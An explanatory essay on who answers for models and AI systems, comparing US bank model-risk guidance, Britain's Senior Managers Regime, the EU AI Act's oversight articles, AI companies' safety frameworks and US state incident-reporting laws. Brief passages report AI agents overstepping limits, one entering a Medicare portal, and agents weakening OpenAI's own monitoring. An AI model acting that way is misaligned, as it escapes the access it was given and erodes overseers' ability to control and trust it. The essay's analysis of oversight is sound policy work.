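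The guidance has less detail on what happens when one of these people leaves. The inventory should list who is responsible for developing and validating each model, and the documentation should be clear enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and where it fails. The Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledge that people who know a model well may not see the point of writing this down, so the regulators want banks to provide incentives. The engineer at the furniture shop might have recorded her Friday reviews if somebody had rewarded her for it. But the outgoing and incoming people don't have to talk, and the newcomer doesn't have to accept the job aloud, as an incident commander does.

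### A spreadsheet error at JPMorgan

No public study appears to compare model failures at banks that followed the guidance closely with failures at banks that didn't. Outsiders would find such a study hard to do because bank examinations are confidential.

Less than a year later, in January 2012, a JPMorgan investment office began using a new model to estimate how much its trades could lose in a day. An independent internal team had reviewed and approved the model. The bank's 2013 report found that staff ran it by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This error halved the apparent movement and made the trades look safer than they were. For example, a rise from 2 to 3 percent is a change of 40 percent of the average (2.5) but only 20 percent of the sum (5). The office lost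 more than $6 billion that year.

JPMorgan had independent reviewers, but they were under pressure to approve the model quickly and tested it too little. A bank can evidently fill the right roles without getting an effective challenge. Still, this isn't strong evidence against the guidance, which was only nine months old. The trades would also have lost money with a correct model, though the bank might have stopped them sooner.

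The complaint that the guidance mostly produced paperwork has some official support. In 2025 the OCC told community banks (small local lenders) that it did not require them to validate their models every year. This clarification, cited in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), suggests that some banks or examiners had been treating annual validation as compulsory.

### From "should" to "may"

In April 2026, American regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's shorter and looser *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

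| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a model | A model owner | "The individual(s) responsible for key activities" |
| Who can force a change | Risk-control staff, who can restrict the model's use | Independent experts with enough standing in the bank |
| Names in the inventory | Those responsible for development and validation | Left to the bank |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not yet an issue | Excluded |
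| A bank that ignores the guidance | Falls short of supervisors' expectations | Faces no criticism for that alone |

The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, so banks still have some reason to be careful. Oddly, the guidance covers the kind of credit score that banks have used for decades but not an AI agent that moves customers' money. The regulators say they left such AI out because it is new and changing rapidly. An opinion piece in American Banker objected that this leaves bankers to sort out the hardest questions themselves.

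The OCC gave a partial answer in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, following an executive order.) One of the framework's six pillars covers who monitors a system and who is accountable for it. The OCC also suggests classifying systems by what could go wrong instead of by how advanced they are, since a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed and approved the content, but does not name that person.

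Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a framework that creates no enforceable requirements. A bank "may" identify an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, and it "may" document when a human should suspend an agent. One definition is better than most because it describes a person supervising a running system as having "authority and practical ability to intervene".

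Examiners can still question banks about their use of AI. By June they had begun to do so in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. There is dispute over how far they can press a bank that gives poor answers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

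### Personal responsibility in British banks

Britain's approach started with senior managers rather than models. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped punishment by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016.

A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. A written statement sets out what the manager is responsible for, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what, which should show any area without a manager. When the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine that manager personally if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who never looked has a weak defence, so the rule directly addresses the strategic ignorance that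 Owens and colleagues suspect in some hospitals.

British regulators also require a bank to take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager all the information they could reasonably expect to need, and the regulators encourage the departing manager to write a handover note. A similar rule on Piper Alpha would have made someone responsible for the quality of the 18:00 handover as well as for the pump.

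Since 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks' safety, has expected certain large banks to make one senior manager responsible for model risk. This manager answers for the bank's whole system of controls, whereas an American model owner answered for a particular model. The British version makes it harder for senior people to avoid responsibility, but the manager may have little direct contact with any one model and depends on others to report when it goes wrong.

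Regulators have used the regime against at least one technology manager. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, because he had not made sure that a key supplier was ready. He had the authority and time to ask for better evidence, so the term "moral crumple zone" does not fit him well.

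It is harder to say whether the regime has changed behaviour in general. In the regulator's own evaluation, published in 2020, most banks and insurers that responded said it had, but they were answering the body that supervises them. Fines on senior managers have been rare, which could mean that managers are behaving better or that cases are hard to prove. Firms have complained about forms and slow approvals, and in 2025 the Treasury set out plans to halve the regime's burden. It did not propose to drop personal responsibility, which suggests that the complaints were mostly about the cost of administering the regime.

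### Three articles of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act splits the duty to watch *high-risk* AI systems between the developer, which the law calls the *provider*, and the deployer. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications, assess borrowers or serve as safety components in products.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design should also help that person stay aware of the temptation to trust the system automatically. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, warn the provider about risks, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous.

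Article 72 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) requires a provider, after selling a system, to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on its performance throughout its lifetime. Some of that data "may be provided by deployers", so a provider could still see little of what happens at a customer that shares nothing. Even so, a vendor with hundreds of hospital customers would have to look for patterns that no single nurse could see.

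National authorities enforce these duties and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act names roles, not individuals, and has no handover rule like Britain's. But the deployer's duty to assign an overseer continues after one leaves, so leaving the post empty would be a breach. The furniture shop's refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, so these duties would not have applied to it.

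Baum and colleagues argue that Article 14's idea of oversight assumes identifiable moments when a person can step in, and that an agent may have no such moments. They consider their own proposal, which combines rules set in advance with later inspection, arguably compatible with the article. If regulators agree, a deployer could comply without anyone watching most of the agent's actions as they happen, which would make the quality of the later inspection much more important.

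### Two people for a face match

Article 14 sets a minimum number of human checkers for one kind of system: those that identify people remotely from their face or another physical feature. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

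"Separately" is the most useful word in the rule. If neither person knows the other's answer, the second can't simply rely on the first, as people in the Berlin experiments tended to do. But both could still look at the same blurred photograph and make the same mistake. The rule would be stronger if it required one of them to use other evidence, such as an identity document.

Having two people each check every alert could be a lot of work. The South Wales police trials averaged 179 alerts per event, which would have meant about 358 checks at each event. Showing the second person only the matches that the first had accepted would reduce the work, but the second person would then know the first one's answer.

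A large exception also lets police, border, immigration and asylum authorities do without the second person where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely to use face recognition, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest.

### The dates in force in December 2026

The duties in these articles do not yet bind providers or deployers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before many of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

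The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the new dates. Rules for the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit and biometrics, will apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

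Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Until they publish more, a company has to decide largely by itself how much training or support is enough for an overseer.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment's changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could criticize the delay on the same grounds, because more time doesn't settle what an overseer needs. Deployers could, however, use the extra year or more to find out.

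### Named roles at AI companies

The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025, and the EU began enforcing them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The European Parliament points out that following the code, unlike following an official standard, does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

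The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and includes a commitment on allocating responsibility. It separates four jobs:

| Job | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company handles severe risks | A committee of the board |
| Managing those risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who does not run research or products |
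| Giving assurance that it is adequate | An internal auditor or outside assessor |

This looks a lot like American model risk management, with an owner, an independent controller and an auditor. The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. But the third job is mostly to monitor how the company handles severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It does not make anyone responsible for noticing problems such as Thai characters starting to appear in Claude's English answers.

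The companies' own frameworks are clearest about who decides on a release. In the 2025 versions, Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who also handled reports that the company had broken its safety policy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation to the leadership, and a board committee could reverse the leadership's decision. Google DeepMind relied on internal councils, including one for the safety of very advanced AI.

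A release decision has a date, a file of evidence and someone who must say yes or no, but a fault can begin at any time after release, when nobody has a decision to make. The 2025 frameworks require some monitoring after release, especially for dangerous misuse, but they do not name an officer responsible for a model's everyday behaviour. A company may well have such a person on an internal rota, but outsiders don't know who it is or whether that person can withdraw the model.

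A framework built around release can also fail to cover what happens before release. A committee that only approved releases would have had no reason to discuss the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal.

Anthropic announced in 2024 that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had taken over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish. That put a known person in the post, though a chief science officer who leads research would not be independent enough for the third job in the code. Anthropic could give that job to someone else. At OpenAI, the first head of the team that studies severe risks moved to other work in 2024, and at the end of 2025 Sam Altman was publicly advertising for a new head. The Safety Advisory Group could continue without a head of that team. Giving a decision to a group has this advantage, but each member can leave it to the others to object.

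### Incident reports in California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

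These laws place the duty on the company and let it choose who reports, but they are more specific about who receives the report. OpenAI had to find an inbox for the Medicare portal, whereas a developer in California knows which office to contact, and that office must provide a way to receive reports.

The definition of an incident is narrow. In California it mainly covers events that kill or injure people, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. If an agent took statistics from a government website and hurt nobody, that would probably not count. The October cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring might count, but a company could reasonably dispute whether they made a catastrophe more likely.

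California also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This at least gives someone outside the company a reason to ask about systems that have no customers. State law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters when the person who notices a problem doesn't decide whether to disclose it.

### Overseers who can only take the blame

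A named overseer with no time or information can do little except take the blame when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring a name makes matters worse because it creates such a "moral crumple zone" in advance. The employer can point to a signed statement and the regulator to a completed form, while the overseer approves whatever appears on the screen.

The objection is a good one against rules that only name who must watch. But rules can also require what makes the job possible, and the rules described here already do so to some extent.

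| | Power to act | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 | Control staff can restrict a model | The owner must supply what validators need | "Appropriate resources" for validation |
| Senior Managers Regime | Comes with a senior post | Handover material for newcomers | No set amount |
| AI Act | The overseer can override or stop the system | The system must be understandable to its overseer | "Necessary support", undefined |
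| EU code of practice | Depends on the job | Access to relevant information | Enough staff and money for each job |

The rules are weakest on time. A company that uses AI to sort 400 job applications a day could name one person to oversee it, leave them as overloaded as the code reviewers Romanchuk and Bondar describe, and still call this adequate support. A stricter rule could make the company state how long a check takes and how many systems or cases each overseer has. If a proper check took five minutes, the company would have to hire four more people, slow the system down, or admit that most applications go unchecked. Checking a sample may be sensible, but the overseer should not be held responsible for the other applications as if they had read them.

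In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report similar conditions from a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. They add that an overseer needs procedures for escalating and fixing problems. AI agents make all these conditions harder to meet. The model, the software around it and the tools it uses may come from different companies, so the record that would explain a mistake can belong to another company. A law that gives duties to a "provider" and a "deployer" does not always fit this arrangement.

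Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to work out when the duty to monitor or intervene should pass from one party to another, and who can suspend an agent after an update. That would be a useful addition to the AI Act, which requires a deployer to assign an overseer but barely addresses what happens when the system changes after the overseer has been trained. It would also go further than a sponsor rule, which assigns a new sponsor when the current one leaves but not when the agent changes.

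Somebody also has to check, before an accident, that the overseer has what the rule requires. The 2011 banking guidance gave this task to internal auditors, who were supposed to assess whether validators had the skill, independence and standing to report a problem. An auditor of the hiring system could ask the overseer to show a case they had reversed, or to stop the system during a planned test. If the overseer had never been able to do either, they would then have evidence of that while the employer could still fix the role.
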